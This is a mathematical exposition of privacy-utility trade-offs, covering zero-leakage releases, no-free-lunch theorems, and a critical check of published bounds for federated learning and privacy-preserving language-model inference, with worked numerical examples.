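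When Y has at least three values and S has at least as many as Y, the distributions P(s|y) are linearly dependent only if their probabilities happen to satisfy an exact equation. A table estimated from survey data will hardly ever do so. Adding more viewers doesn't create dependence, because the table of P(s|y) for n independent yes-or-no ratings is a product of n copies of an invertible table and is therefore invertible. This is why no finite block in the hashing example reaches zero leakage.

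*Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (2017) notes that the condition applies to any measure of dependence that is zero only for independent variables, which the probability of guessing S in one try is not. In their work on estimation under privacy constraints, Asoodeh and colleagues know of no general condition for this case, although linear dependence is again the deciding condition if S and Y are both uniform.

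Rassouli and Gündüz (2017), in *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation*, use linear programming to find the best zero-leakage release for several kinds of utility. In the earlier example where S has two values and Y has four, a recipient guessing Y without a release is wrong half the time. The best zero-leakage release reduces this to 28%. If the recipient estimates Y as a number from 1 to 4, a different zero-leakage release reduces the mean squared error from 1.11 to 0.24.

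Some harmless information is easy to identify. Suppose a shop wants to hide whether a customer is pregnant, and the customer has bought one of four equally popular products: prenatal vitamins of brand A or B, or beer of brand C or D. The kind of product suggests whether the customer is pregnant, but the brand adds no further evidence. The shop can publish a statement such as "if vitamins, then A; if beer, then D", giving the true brand for the kind the customer bought and a randomly drawn brand for the other. This discloses 1 of the 2 bits in the purchase and leaks nothing about pregnancy.

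Rassouli and Gündüz prove that values of Y with identical lists P(s|y) always allow a release of this sort, and that nothing more is available if and only if the distinct lists are linearly independent. In the documentary example all three lists differ, so this method yields nothing to publish, even though 0.918 bits are available.

For some continuous data, by contrast, zero leakage rules out any utility. Rassouli and Gündüz show this for jointly normal, correlated S and Y when the release is computed from Y alone. S is then a linear function of Y plus normal noise, so the recipient's belief about S is a blurred version of their belief about Y. A Fourier transform can undo this blurring, so two releases that lead to the same belief about S must also lead to the same belief about Y.

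At the other extreme, let S be a fair bit, and let Y be uniform between 0 and 1 when S = 0 and between 0 and 2 when S = 1. The fractional part of Y is uniform in both cases, so publishing it as Z leaks nothing about S, while I(Y;Z) is infinite. Yet the mean squared error in estimating Y falls only from 0.27 to 0.19. Rassouli and Gündüz use this example to argue against trusting mutual information as a measure of utility for continuous data.

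### What access to the private data adds

According to Rassouli and Gündüz, for observed data W in general, a useful release with zero leakage exists exactly when some change in the probabilities of W alters the distribution of Y but not that of S. If W = S, no such change exists. If the mechanism sees both S and Y, such a change exists unless Y is a function of S.

The **functional representation lemma** explains how access to S helps. For any S and Y with finitely many values, there is a variable Z that is independent of S and that determines Y once S is known. The construction takes three steps:

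1. For each private value s, divide the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces, one for each y, with lengths P(y|s).
2. Given the actual s and y, pick a random point in the piece that belongs to y under the division for s. The point is uniform on the whole interval whatever s is, so it is independent of S.
3. Overlay the divisions for all the private values, and publish only which of the resulting segments contains the point.

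In the film example, 20% of party 0 and 80% of party 1 liked the film. Both divisions can start with "disliked" and end with "liked", with the cut at 0.8 for party 0 and at 0.2 for party 1. Points below 0.2 then mean "disliked" for both parties, points above 0.8 mean "liked" for both, and points in between mean "disliked" for party 0 and "liked" for party 1. If the app publishes a blank for the middle segment, it publishes the true rating for 40% of viewers and a blank for the other 60%, in the same proportions for both parties. This discloses 0.4 bits about the rating and leaks nothing about party, whereas an app with access only to the rating could disclose nothing without leakage.

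Zamani and colleagues prove that this is the best possible. For fair bits that differ with probability θ, the most any mechanism can disclose at zero leakage is 2θ bits.

With more than two ratings, the order of the pieces matters. For the documentary, putting the pieces in rating order for both parties gives a release that discloses 0.85 bits, less than the 0.918 bits available without S. If the app instead arranges them to overlap as much as possible, it can publish the exact rating for every indifferent viewer and 40% of the others, and "strong opinion" for the rest. This discloses 1.185 bits, the most that any zero-leakage release can. The two parties' rating distributions are a total variation distance of 0.4 apart, so at least 40% of releases must stand for different ratings in the two parties, and each of those leaves one bit of uncertainty.

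When S and Y are jointly normal, the mechanism can predict Y from S by linear regression and publish the prediction error. Rassouli and Gündüz show that this error is independent of S and discloses −log₂|ρ| bits about Y, where ρ is the correlation between S and Y. For example, it discloses half a bit when ρ² = ½.

An app with access to S can produce a release that has zero leakage on its own but still reveals party to someone who knows the rating. Suppose a friend already knows that the viewer liked the film, which makes party 1 80% likely. If the friend then sees a blank, which happens 60% of the time, only party 1 is possible. An app that works from Y alone cannot create this risk, because Z then gives no further information about S to anyone who already knows Y.

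### Allowing a little leakage

Suppose the mechanism may leak up to ε bits, with ε below I(S;Y). When it sees only Y, the greatest disclosure G(ε) satisfies

ε × H(Y)/I(S;Y) ≤ G(ε) ≤ H(Y|S) + ε.

The mechanism reaches the lower bound by publishing Y with probability ε/I(S;Y) and sending a blank otherwise. The upper bound is the log-loss inequality again. Asoodeh and colleagues also show that G is concave, so each further bit of leakage allows no more additional disclosure than the one before. The lower bound therefore rises if a useful release is possible at zero leakage, because G(ε) lies on or above the straight line from G(0) to the point where the mechanism publishes Y in full.

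For the film rating, the lower bound is exact, and each bit leaked about party allows 3.6 bits to be disclosed about the rating. For the documentary, leaking 0.01 bits allows between 0.954 and 1.410 bits to be disclosed. The range is wide, but even its lower end is slightly above the 0.918 bits available at zero leakage.

If the mechanism sees S as well, the upper bound is unchanged. Zamani and colleagues extend the functional representation lemma to releases that leak ε bits, by sometimes adding the private value itself to the release. Their simplest lower bound on the greatest disclosure is

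H(Y|S) − H(S|Y) + ε.

This is weak when Y leaves much of S uncertain. At zero leakage it guarantees only 0.585 bits for the documentary, about half of the true 1.185. A stronger version of the lemma gives a second bound, which at zero leakage is

H(Y|S) − log₂(I(S;Y) + 1) − 4.

The second bound is more useful for large records. If Y contains 115 bits and S contains 65, and they share 15 of those bits, a release with zero leakage can disclose at most 100 bits about Y. The simple bound guarantees that 50 bits can be disclosed, while the second guarantees 92. For a single film rating, the second bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing.

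The bounds meet when S is a function of Y, as a person's district is a function of their address. The greatest disclosure is then exactly H(Y|S) + ε, whether or not the mechanism also sees S, so each further bit of disclosure requires exactly one more bit of leakage.

### The "no free lunch" theorem about assumptions

The results so far fix the distribution of the data and compare mechanisms. In a 2011 theorem also called "no free lunch", Kifer and Machanavajjhala instead start from a mechanism and consider what happens when the distribution is unrestricted.

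Suppose a sensitive question has k possible answers, and that for each answer there is a database whose release an attacker can recognise with probability at least 1 − t. Suppose also that the data are equally likely to be any of these k databases, and that the attacker knows this. The attacker's chance of guessing the answer is 1 in k before the release and at least 1 − t afterwards. A mechanism useful enough to let an attacker tell such databases apart is therefore unsafe under some distribution.

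The theorem also applies to differential privacy. Suppose the earlier household, whose ten members always catch an infection together, has a 50% chance of being infected. The geometric mechanism with ε = 1 publishes a noisy count of the infected members. An attacker who reads 5 or more as ten infections, and anything lower as none, is right about any given member 99.7% of the time. If infections were independent, the published count could change the odds that any one member is infected by a factor of at most 2.72.

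The theorem rules out a useful release that is harmless under every distribution. Perfect privacy under every distribution would require the release to be independent of S however S relates to the data. S could be the data itself, so the release would have to be independent of the data and could not be useful. The theorem does not show that privacy and utility conflict in any particular problem. Under the distribution given for the documentary, for example, publishing whether the viewer was indifferent is harmless.

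Machanavajjhala's (2012) lecture notes, *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*, use correlated data to argue for privacy definitions tailored to each domain. Dwork and Naor had already obtained a related impossibility result for attackers with outside knowledge. For example, someone who knows that a colleague is exactly five centimetres shorter than the average resident of a town learns the colleague's height when the town publishes that average, even if the colleague has never lived there.

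According to *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023), these two results are why researchers generally consider it impossible to guarantee limits on what an attacker can infer. The paper re-examines that view and stresses that Dwork and Naor's proof also needs assumptions. A holder who is willing to state a distribution can give such a guarantee, but its reliability depends on how accurate that distribution is. If every indifferent viewer of the documentary turned out to belong to the same party, the release that was supposed to leak nothing would reveal the party of a third of the audience.

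## The no-free-lunch theorem for federated learning

In federated learning, clients send a server updates to a shared model instead of their data. For this setting, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2022) derive a lower bound on a weighted sum of leakage and utility loss in *No free lunch theorem for security and utility in federated learning*. By the general condition above, such a bound can have fixed weights and a positive constant only if no mechanism brings both leakage and utility loss to zero. Working through their proof gives a different constant and a narrower range of mechanisms to which the theorem applies.

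### What an update reveals

Training runs in rounds:

1. The server sends the current global model to every client.
2. Each client improves the model on its own data.
3. The client applies a protection mechanism to the result, for example by adding noise, and uploads it.
4. The server averages the uploads into a new global model.

The rounds continue until the global model stops improving. The server is honest but curious, like the recipient in earlier sections, and sees every upload. Zhang and colleagues restrict it to polynomial-time attacks, which matters when clients encrypt their uploads.

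An upload can reveal the data completely. Suppose a hospital fits a linear model to a single patient, aged 62 with a blood pressure of 140, and uploads the gradient of the squared error, which lists how fast the squared error changes with each parameter. The gradient for each weight is twice the prediction error times the patient's corresponding value, and the gradient for the constant term is twice the prediction error. If the server receives −12.4, −28 and −0.2, it can divide the first two numbers by the last to get 62 and 140.

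With larger networks, the server has to search for data that would have produced the gradient it received. Zhang and colleagues cite attacks of this kind that recovered training images down to individual pixels. These attacks work better when the attacker has prior knowledge, such as what an image shows or that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

In the notation used so far, client k's private data S_k are its whole dataset, the observed data W_k are its trained model, and the release Z_k is the version of that model it uploads. The useful output is the averaged model.

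### Jensen-Shannon leakage and the constrained problem

The **Jensen-Shannon divergence** compares two distributions P and Q with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P‖Q) = ½D(P‖M) + ½D(Q‖M).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric, and it is always finite because M gives positive probability to every outcome that P or Q does. With natural logarithms it is at most ln 2, so its square root is at most about 0.83. The square root also satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance between two distributions is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. Zhang and colleagues choose this measure because their proof needs the triangle inequality, which the Kullback-Leibler divergence does not satisfy.

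An honest film report moves the service's belief about party from 50–50 to 80–20, which scores 0.23 on this scale. A report under the two-coin rule scores 0.11.

The theorem compares three beliefs that the server might hold about client k's data: B_k before any upload, O_k after an unprotected upload, and A_k after a protected one. The last two are averages over possible uploads. If P_k is the distribution of the unprotected model and Q_k that of the protected one, then

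O_k(s) = Σ P(s|w)P_k(w) and A_k(s) = Σ P(s|w)Q_k(w),

where the sums run over models w. The leakage ε_p is the average of √JS(A_k‖B_k) over the clients.

For utility, let P and Q be the distributions of the global model without and with protection. The utility loss ε_u is the expected utility under P minus the expected utility under Q, averaged over the clients' data. Utility could be accuracy, for instance. The holder's problem is then

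minimise ε_u over all mechanisms, subject to ε_p ≤ ε.

This is the constrained problem from the start, with Jensen-Shannon leakage in the constraint. The theorem does not solve it but gives a lower bound that the solution must respect:

C1 ≤ ε_p + C2·ε_u.

### The proof in three steps

The constant C1 is the average of √JS(O_k‖B_k), or what the uploads would leak without protection.

**Step 1: the triangle inequality.** For each client,

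√JS(O_k‖B_k) ≤ √JS(A_k‖B_k) + √JS(A_k‖O_k).

The left side averages to C1 and the first term on the right averages to ε_p. The rest of the right side is the change in belief that protection causes.

**Step 2: a small change in the upload changes beliefs only a little.** Let ξ be the largest absolute value of log[P(s|w)/P(s)], over all clients, datasets and models. For any one dataset s, the largest and smallest values of P(s|w) then differ by a factor of at most e^{2ξ}. Write m(s) for the smallest, and drop the subscript k. Protection moves a total probability of TV(P_k,Q_k) from some models to others, so

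|A(s) − O(s)| ≤ m(s)(e^{2ξ} − 1)·TV(P_k,Q_k).

Let M now be the average of A and O. Zhang and colleagues show that

JS(A‖O) ≤ ½ Σ |A(s) − O(s)| × |log[M(s)/O(s)]|.

The logarithm is at most |M(s) − O(s)| divided by the smaller of M(s) and O(s). The numerator is half of |A(s) − O(s)| and the denominator is at least m(s), so the logarithm is at most ½(e^{2ξ} − 1)·TV(P_k,Q_k). The values m(s) add up to at most 1. Multiplying the two bounds, summing over s and taking the square root gives

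√JS(A‖O) ≤ ½(e^{2ξ} − 1)·TV(P_k,Q_k).

Together with step 1, this gives an inequality that doesn't mention utility, which I'll label the belief inequality:

C1 ≤ ε_p + ½(e^{2ξ} − 1) × average of TV(P_k,Q_k).

**Step 3: a changed global model is a worse one.** A model is near-optimal if its utility is within Δ of the best possible. Zhang and colleagues take Δ to be the largest margin for which near-optimal models make up at most TV(P,Q)/2 of the protected distribution Q, and they assume that Δ is positive. The proof also treats every unprotected global model as having the best possible utility. Protection moves a probability of TV(P,Q) away from these models. At most half of that amount can land on near-optimal models, and the rest lands on models that are worse by more than Δ. Therefore

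ε_u ≥ (Δ/2)·TV(P,Q).

The belief inequality concerns individual uploads, while step 3 concerns the global model. The ratio γ, the average of TV(P_k,Q_k) divided by TV(P,Q), links them.

### The constant

The checks that follow do not appear in the paper, but they need nothing beyond its definitions. The first is to combine the steps. By the definition of γ and step 3, the average of TV(P_k,Q_k) is at most 2γε_u/Δ. Putting this into the belief inequality gives

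C2 = γ(e^{2ξ} − 1)/Δ.

The printed constant is γ(e^{2ξ} − 1)/(4Δ), a quarter of that. A smaller C2 makes the theorem stronger, so the slip overstates the result.

With C1 = 0.3, ξ = 1, Δ = 0.05 and γ = 1, the derived C2 is 128. If a mechanism cuts leakage to 0.1, the theorem implies a utility loss of at least 0.2/128, or about 0.0016. If utility is accuracy, that is about a sixth of a percentage point. With the printed constant, the minimum loss would be 0.0063.

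A small example shows that the printed version can be false. One client holds a secret bit, and its trained model moves the server's belief from 50% to 55%, so C1 = 0.035. Protection replaces that model with one of two others, chosen by a fair coin, neither of which contains any information about the bit. One is as accurate as the original, and the other is worse by slightly more than Δ. Leakage is zero and the utility loss is about Δ/2. With the printed constant, the right side of the theorem is 0.029, which is less than C1, so the inequality fails. With the derived constant, the right side is 0.117 and the inequality holds.

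The theorem statement also defines γ using the sum of the clients' distances, whereas the proof uses their average. With the sum, the printed C2 is K/4 times the derived one for K clients, so it is still too small for fewer than four clients, and valid but looser than necessary for more than four.

### Light protection is not covered

Step 3 relies on two conditions that pull against each other. Every unprotected global model is optimal, and near-optimal models make up at most TV(P,Q)/2 of the protected distribution. But the two distributions overlap by 1 − TV(P,Q), and everything in the overlap is optimal. So

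1 − TV(P,Q) ≤ TV(P,Q)/2,

which means that TV(P,Q) must be at least 2/3. If a mechanism changes the distribution of the global model by only 0.1, at least 90% of the protected models are optimal, while the assumption allows 5%. No positive Δ exists, and the theorem does not apply.

The belief inequality has no such restriction, but it is informative only when protected and unprotected uploads are close together. With C1 = 0.3 and ξ = 1, it implies nonzero leakage only if the average distance between them is below 0.094. For any ξ, this threshold is below ½.

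Whenever the theorem applies, the conditions of step 3 already guarantee at least as large a utility loss as the theorem does, however much the mechanism leaks. Under these conditions, at least half of the protected models are worse than the best by more than Δ and none of the unprotected ones are, so the utility loss is at least Δ/2. In the numerical example this is 0.025, sixteen times the theorem's bound. The theorem's bound is never the larger of the two, because the belief inequality limits C1 − ε_p to at most ½(e^{2ξ} − 1)γ·TV(P,Q), and dividing by C2 leaves at most (Δ/2)·TV(P,Q), which cannot exceed Δ/2.

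Requiring every unprotected model to be optimal is also a strong assumption. Training usually involves randomness, so different runs end with slightly different accuracy. An unprotected model may also overfit its training data, in which case a little noise can improve its accuracy on new data and make ε_u negative. *A Unified Learn-to-Distort-Data Framework* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2024) explicitly includes this optimality in a definition, whereas the 2022 paper introduces it in the middle of the proof.

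### A different weight for every mechanism

The weight C2 in the trade-off theorem contains Δ and γ, which both depend on the mechanism. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe C2 as constant only for a given choice of mechanism, utility measure and data. If the weights were fixed, a designer could use the theorem to compare mechanisms, because any reduction in leakage would require a loss of utility at a known rate.

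The dependence can be large. Suppose the model has one parameter. Without protection, each client's training always ends at a particular number, and these numbers average to the best value. To protect its data, each client adds normal noise with standard deviation 1 before uploading, and the utility loss is the squared error of the averaged parameter. Every total variation distance is then 1, because a continuous distribution gives any single number probability zero, so γ = 1. The margin Δ is the median squared error.

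| Clients | Utility loss | Δ | C2 if ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0045 | about 1,400 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.000045 | about 140,000 |

Each upload is equally noisy in both rows, so each client leaks the same amount of information to the server. The utility loss falls a hundredfold because the noise averages out, and C2 rises a hundredfold to compensate. If the leakage from the noisy uploads stays a fixed amount below C1, no finite C2 works for every number of clients.

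Any mechanism with a positive utility loss satisfies some inequality of this form, since setting C2 = C1/ε_u makes it true at every level of leakage. The theorem therefore adds information only through its formula for the weight, but Δ is hard to calculate without already knowing how the mechanism affects utility.

The number ξ is also a problem. It can depend on the protection mechanism, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as independent, because they define it over every model that can occur with or without protection, and noise can produce models that ordinary training never would. It also grows quickly when attacks succeed. Suppose a client holds one of 1,000 equally likely images, and some upload lets the server identify the image with 99.9% confidence, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the others. Then e^{2ξ} is about a million. With Δ = 0.05 and γ = 1, C2 is about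 20 million, and since C1 cannot exceed 0.83, the theorem's lower bound on utility loss is at most 0.00000004. If an upload can rule out even one possible dataset, ξ is infinite and the lower bound is zero.

The 2024 paper restates the theorem with total variation distance and with a skewed Jensen-Shannon divergence, which gives the two beliefs unequal weights. It calls Δ the "majority gap" and lists the protection mechanism among the things Δ depends on. Its weight for the skewed divergence contains the factor 2/Δ from step 3, although its Δ is a sum over clients. For total variation, the paper keeps the old factor of 1/(4Δ) and a left side that still measures Jensen-Shannon divergence. The paper's own bound on the change in belief would instead give a weight of 4γ/Δ times the largest change in the probability of any dataset.

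Other lower bounds for federated learning avoid weights that depend on the mechanism by fixing the privacy requirement and considering every algorithm that meets it. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) requires (ε,δ)-differential privacy for each client's entire dataset. For n clients and d parameters, it constructs a training problem on which every such algorithm has an expected squared error of order at least

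d·log(1/δ)/(ε²n²),

with the other features of the problem held fixed. Halving ε quadruples this floor, and doubling the number of clients cuts it to a quarter. The minimax bound of Auddy and colleagues likewise covers every private procedure with a given number of training rounds. Their proof tracks how far the privacy requirement shrinks the statistical information that each client contributes. Both results concern the hardest problems in a class, so a particular training task may be easier, but a designer cannot escape them by switching mechanisms.

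### Averaging the server's beliefs

The definitions of O_k and A_k average the server's beliefs before measuring how far they have moved. If P_k is the overall distribution of client k's model, taking in all the datasets the client might have had, then

O_k(s) = Σ P(s|w)P(w) = P(s) = B_k(s).

The average belief is the prior, so C1 = 0 and the theorem holds trivially. In the film example, averaging hides the leakage. Half of the honest reports move the service's belief to 80–20 and the other half move it to 20–80. Each report scores 0.23 on the Jensen-Shannon scale, but the two beliefs average to 50–50, which scores zero.

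One remedy is to let P_k describe only the randomness in training on the client's actual dataset. For a viewer in party 1, the average belief in party 1 is then 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%, and C1 is 0.13, though averaging still hides some of the leakage.

A better remedy is to calculate √JS for each upload and then average, which gives the full 0.23. The belief inequality still holds with the same constant. To see why, we can pair each unprotected model with a protected one so that the two are identical with the highest possible probability, 1 − TV(P_k,Q_k). Identical models produce identical beliefs. For all other pairs, step 2 limits the distance between the beliefs to ½(e^{2ξ} − 1). Averaging over all pairs multiplies this limit by TV(P_k,Q_k), as before.

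Another problem is that O_k and A_k use the same P(s|w), so the server interprets a protected model as if it were unprotected. Suppose the film app discards the rating and reports a fair coin toss. The report contains no information about party, so a service that knows the rule learns nothing. A service that treats the report as a real rating still moves its belief about party to 80–20, and measuring each report separately would record a leakage of 0.23. Earlier sections assumed that the recipient knows the mechanism. For such a recipient the belief inequality can fail, because the coin toss has the same overall distribution as the true ratings. The total variation distance and the leakage are therefore both zero, while C1 is 0.23.

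### Noise and missing parameters

Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem to several protection mechanisms, beginning with normal noise. They assume that each client's n parameters are independent and normally distributed with variances σ_i², and that the client adds noise of variance σ_ε² to each. The results depend on

τ = min{1, σ_ε²·√(Σ 1/σ_i⁴)}.

The appendix proves that leakage is at least C1 − (3/2)·½(e^{2ξ} − 1)·τ. The main text omits the factor of 3/2 and divides the subtracted term by the number of clients, which the proof does not justify. For 100 clients, this makes the subtracted term in the main text 150 times too small.

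The paper gives only an upper limit on the utility loss ε_u, equal to τ times a constant that is itself an upper limit on utility. As the noise grows, the lower limit on leakage falls and the upper limit on utility loss rises. Neither change shows that noise reduces utility, because the loss could be zero whatever its upper limit. The limits also stop being informative for large models. With a million parameters of equal variance, τ reaches 1 when the noise has a thousandth of that variance, and the upper limit on utility loss is then the largest utility that any model can have.

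The full theorem could not fill the gap here. A normal distribution gives positive density to every possible set of parameters, so if every unprotected model is optimal, then every model is optimal and no positive Δ exists. The paper notes that the distribution shrinks to a single point when training converges. Step 3 can then apply, but τ equals 1 for any amount of noise.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the constant γ lies between 1/150 and 150 for normal noise, but under their assumptions it is exactly 1. This is because averaging K uploads shrinks the protected and unprotected distributions around their common mean by the same factor, which leaves the total variation distance between them unchanged.

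Clients can also protect their data by uploading only some of the parameters and replacing the rest with random values. The limits have the same form, with τ replaced by a distance between the true distribution of the missing parameters and the distribution of their substitutes. Uploading more parameters raises the lower limit on leakage and reduces the upper limit on utility loss. If the clients upload everything, the utility loss is zero and leakage is at least C1. Again, there is no lower limit on the utility lost by withholding parameters. Some parameters may contribute nothing to accuracy, and clients could withhold those without losing utility.

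### Distorting the training data instead

Zhang, Xu and Chen apply the protection earlier, by having clients distort their data before training. They choose the model parameters and the distortion together to minimise the training loss, with a minimum size set for the distortion. Leakage is now 1 minus d/D, where d is the average distance between the original records and the attacker's reconstructions, and D is the largest possible distance.

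To turn a leakage bound into a minimum distortion, they prove that a distortion of size x limits leakage to

1 − x/(4D) − c,

where c depends on how quickly the attacker's search improves, and x must be at least 8Dc. But x cannot exceed D, since no record can move further than that, so c is at most 1/8. The lowest leakage that the formula can ever guarantee is therefore 1 − 1/4 − 1/8, or 62.5%. A client that wanted to limit leakage to 10% would need a distortion of at least 3.1D, which is impossible.

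The size of a distortion is also a poor guide to how well it protects data from a server that knows the distortion rule. If every client shifts every record by the same known amount, the server can reverse the shift in its reconstructions.

### Encryption and secret sharing

Homomorphic encryption lets the server add up encrypted models without decrypting them. Zhang and colleagues distinguish two cases. If the server lacks the key, leakage is zero and the utility loss is at least C1/C2. If the server has the key, the utility loss is zero and leakage is at least C1.

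The utility loss in the case without the key arises because the paper measures utility at the server, which cannot read the averaged model and so cannot use it. The clients have the key, so they can download the encrypted average, decrypt it and continue training with the same model they would have had without protection. The paper defines utility loss through the global model's performance on the clients' data, so the loss is zero when measured after decryption.

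Zero leakage depends on limiting the server's computing power, because a server with unlimited time could try every key. The best known attacks on the paper's encryption scheme take time that grows exponentially with the size of the underlying problem, so Zhang and colleagues restrict the attacker to polynomial time.

Secret sharing can hide individual uploads without that restriction. In a simple form of **secure aggregation**, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its upload and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients hold the values 4, 7 and 1 and calculate with remainders after division by 100. The first and second clients share the number 35, the first and third share 80, and the second and third share 62. They upload

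- 4 + 35 + 80 = 119, which leaves 19;
- 7 − 35 + 62 = 34;
- 1 − 80 − 62 = −141, which leaves 59.

Each upload on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, whatever the client's value. The server adds the uploads, gets 112, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 100, which is 12, the correct total.

Zhang and colleagues prove that secret sharing has zero utility loss, because the averaged model is the same as without protection. They explain that this mechanism has no continuous trade-off between privacy and utility, but that the belief inequality still holds. This explanation is correct but incomplete. The belief inequality bounds leakage only by how much the individual uploads change, and random masks change them so much that the bound drops below zero. The full theorem does not apply, because P and Q are the same, all the protected models are optimal, and no positive Δ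 exists.

Secure aggregation therefore brings both of the paper's losses to zero. Privacy and utility do not conflict over individual uploads, because the server needs only their average. They can still conflict over the average itself, which the paper's measure of leakage leaves out. With two clients, each can subtract its own model from the total and recover the other's exactly. The average usually reveals much less about any one client when there are thousands, but the server and the clients still receive it in every round. Limiting what it reveals requires noise or some other change to the model, which brings back the trade-off with utility.

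Secret sharing also requires many more messages, and Zhang and colleagues consider the overhead prohibitive in many federated settings. In the simple scheme, 1,000 clients need 499,500 shared random numbers. If one client drops out after the others have added their masks, the total is wrong until the remaining clients recover the missing masks. Homomorphic encryption needs heavy computation for models with billions of parameters.

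A later extension of the theorem adds this overhead as a third quantity, efficiency reduction. It covers both horizontal federated learning, where clients hold the same kind of data about different people, and vertical federated learning, where they hold different data about the same people. According to the extension, a federated algorithm cannot realistically be expected to provide excellent privacy, utility and efficiency all at once. Secure aggregation is consistent with this result because it reduces leakage and utility loss but requires more messages and computation. Better protocols and faster hardware can reduce this overhead, so the efficiency reduction depends on the available technology as well as the data.

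## The same kind of bound for prompts sent to language models

People often include private details when they ask a language model for help, and the provider has to read the prompt to answer it. *No Free Lunch Theorem for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the federated theorem to this setting. Its proof relies on assumptions that already imply a stronger result than the theorem. A simpler argument gives a sound bound when the whole prompt is private, but that bound can fall to zero when only part of the prompt is private.

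The provider is again honest but curious. The user reaches the model through a commercial interface and cannot change how it runs, so they can protect only the text they send. Language models represent each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of numbers called an embedding. A typical mechanism adds noise to each token's embedding and replaces the token with one whose embedding is close to the noisy embedding.

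### Recovery as leakage

Let P be the distribution of the original prompt's embedding, Q that of the protected one, and N that of an embedding unrelated to the prompt. The user's problem is

minimise ε_u over all mechanisms, subject to ε_p ≤ ξ.

The utility loss ε_u is again the drop in expected utility from P to Q. The leakage ε_p depends on an attacker who makes I successive guesses at the prompt. For each guess, Zhang and colleagues average the token vectors of the guess and of the original, and measure the distance between the two averages. The recovery R is 1 minus the mean of these distances divided by Ω, the largest distance possible. Leakage is the recovery in excess of random guessing:

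ε_p = R(Q) − R(N).

The definition averages the tokens before measuring the distance, so word order has no effect. An attacker who guesses "Ben owes Anna money" when the prompt was "Anna owes Ben money" scores a perfect recovery.

The theorem gives a lower bound on a weighted sum:

(C2/C1)·ε_p + ε_u ≥ C2·TV(P,N).

### Two lemmas and four assumptions

The proof has a lemma for each loss:

ε_p ≥ C1·TV(Q,N) and ε_u ≥ C2·TV(P,Q).

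Multiplying the first by C2/C1 and adding the second gives C2 times the sum of the two distances. By the triangle inequality, that sum is at least TV(P,N).

The theorem's statement names only the first of the following assumptions, but its constants depend on all four:

1. For some positive α, embeddings with utility within α of the best make up at most TV(P,Q)/2 of the protected distribution.
2. The distance between two prompts is at most b times the distance between their embeddings.
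3. The attacker's total error over I guesses is at most g·I^p. For standard search methods p is ½, so the average error shrinks as the guesses continue.
4. Recovery from any protected embedding exceeds recovery from any unrelated one by at least a fraction 1/c of itself.

The constants are then C2 = α/2 and

C1 = (1/c) × [1 − b(1 + g·I^(p−1))/Ω].

Two of these assumptions differ between the statement and the proof. The third, as stated, measures the attacker's error from the original prompt, which would imply that an attacker with enough time always recovers that prompt, whatever the protection. The proof measures the error from the protected prompt, so the attacker ends up near the protected prompt and the remaining error is the mechanism's distortion, which the paper caps at 1. The fourth assumption, as printed, doesn't mention unrelated embeddings, but the proof needs it to cover them.

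The fourth assumption is very strong. If an embedding could arise from both a protected prompt and an unrelated one, the assumption would force the recovery from that embedding to be zero, because a quantity cannot exceed itself. But the second and third assumptions make the recovery from every protected embedding at least c·C1. If C1 is positive, the two distributions therefore cannot overlap, so TV(Q,N) is 1 and every mechanism the theorem covers leaks at least C1. This excludes sending an unrelated prompt, which is the obvious way to leak nothing. It also excludes the paper's own example, normal noise, because normal noise can turn any embedding into any other.

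The utility lemma has the same problem as its federated counterpart, because the appendix again assumes that every unprotected input is optimal. It says this holds "at the convergence step", which makes sense for model training but has no clear meaning for a prompt. Under this assumption, as before, TV(P,Q) must be at least 2/3 and the utility loss at least α/2, which is C2.

So both terms on the left of the theorem are at least C2, while the right side is at most C2. For example, let Ω = 10, b = 2, g = 1, p = ½, I = 100, c = 2 and α = 0.05. Then C1 is 0.39 and C2 is 0.025. The theorem's lower bound on the weighted sum is at most 0.025, but the assumptions already imply a lower bound of 0.05. The assumptions also don't describe a trade-off, since they set a minimum for each loss separately. α and c depend on the mechanism, so the weights change from one mechanism to the next, as they did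 in federated learning.

### The GPT-3.5 experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested an existing system, InferDPT, on news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail collection. They took 50 tokens from an article, replaced tokens using one of 24 levels of differential privacy, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo to continue the text. A smaller model on the user's side, Vicuna-7B, then produced the final continuation. Both models date from 2023.

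To measure leakage, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo to reconstruct the original text. The recovery score R was unusable because the model's answers did not line up token by token with the original. They instead used cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and subtracted the similarity between the original and 50 random tokens. Measured leakage ranged only from about 0 to 0.006, and was sometimes negative. Either the protection was strong at every level, the attack was weak, or the measure was insensitive. They acknowledge that a dedicated recovery method might do better. According to the paper's text, leakage rises with the privacy parameter ε, but according to a figure caption, it rises as ε falls.

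The utility measurements do not match the theorem either, because utility in the theorem depends only on the embedding that the user sends. Vicuna saw the original text as well as GPT-3.5-turbo's continuation, and had instructions to write a new continuation if that one didn't fit. If the user had sent random words, Vicuna could still have continued the article by itself, so the utility loss at zero leakage would be roughly the difference in quality between the two models.

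In the one system tested, less noise went with slightly better recovery and lower utility loss on nine metrics, including word overlap, similarity of meaning and coherence. The experiment cannot test the inequality, because Zhang and colleagues did not estimate α, c or the distances between the distributions.

### A sound bound when the whole prompt is private

Let X be the prompt, Z what the provider receives, and Y the next token, which the model is supposed to predict. If the mechanism sees only the prompt, Z depends on Y only through X, and the data-processing inequality gives

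I(Y;Z) ≤ I(X;Z).

The useful information in the release is part of the information about the prompt, so it cannot exceed the leakage when the whole prompt counts as private. Measure utility loss by how much protection raises the log-loss for Y, which is I(X;Y) − I(Y;Z). Then

leakage + utility loss ≥ I(X;Y).

This is a genuine no-free-lunch bound. Its weights are fixed, its constant depends only on the data, and it needs none of the four assumptions above.

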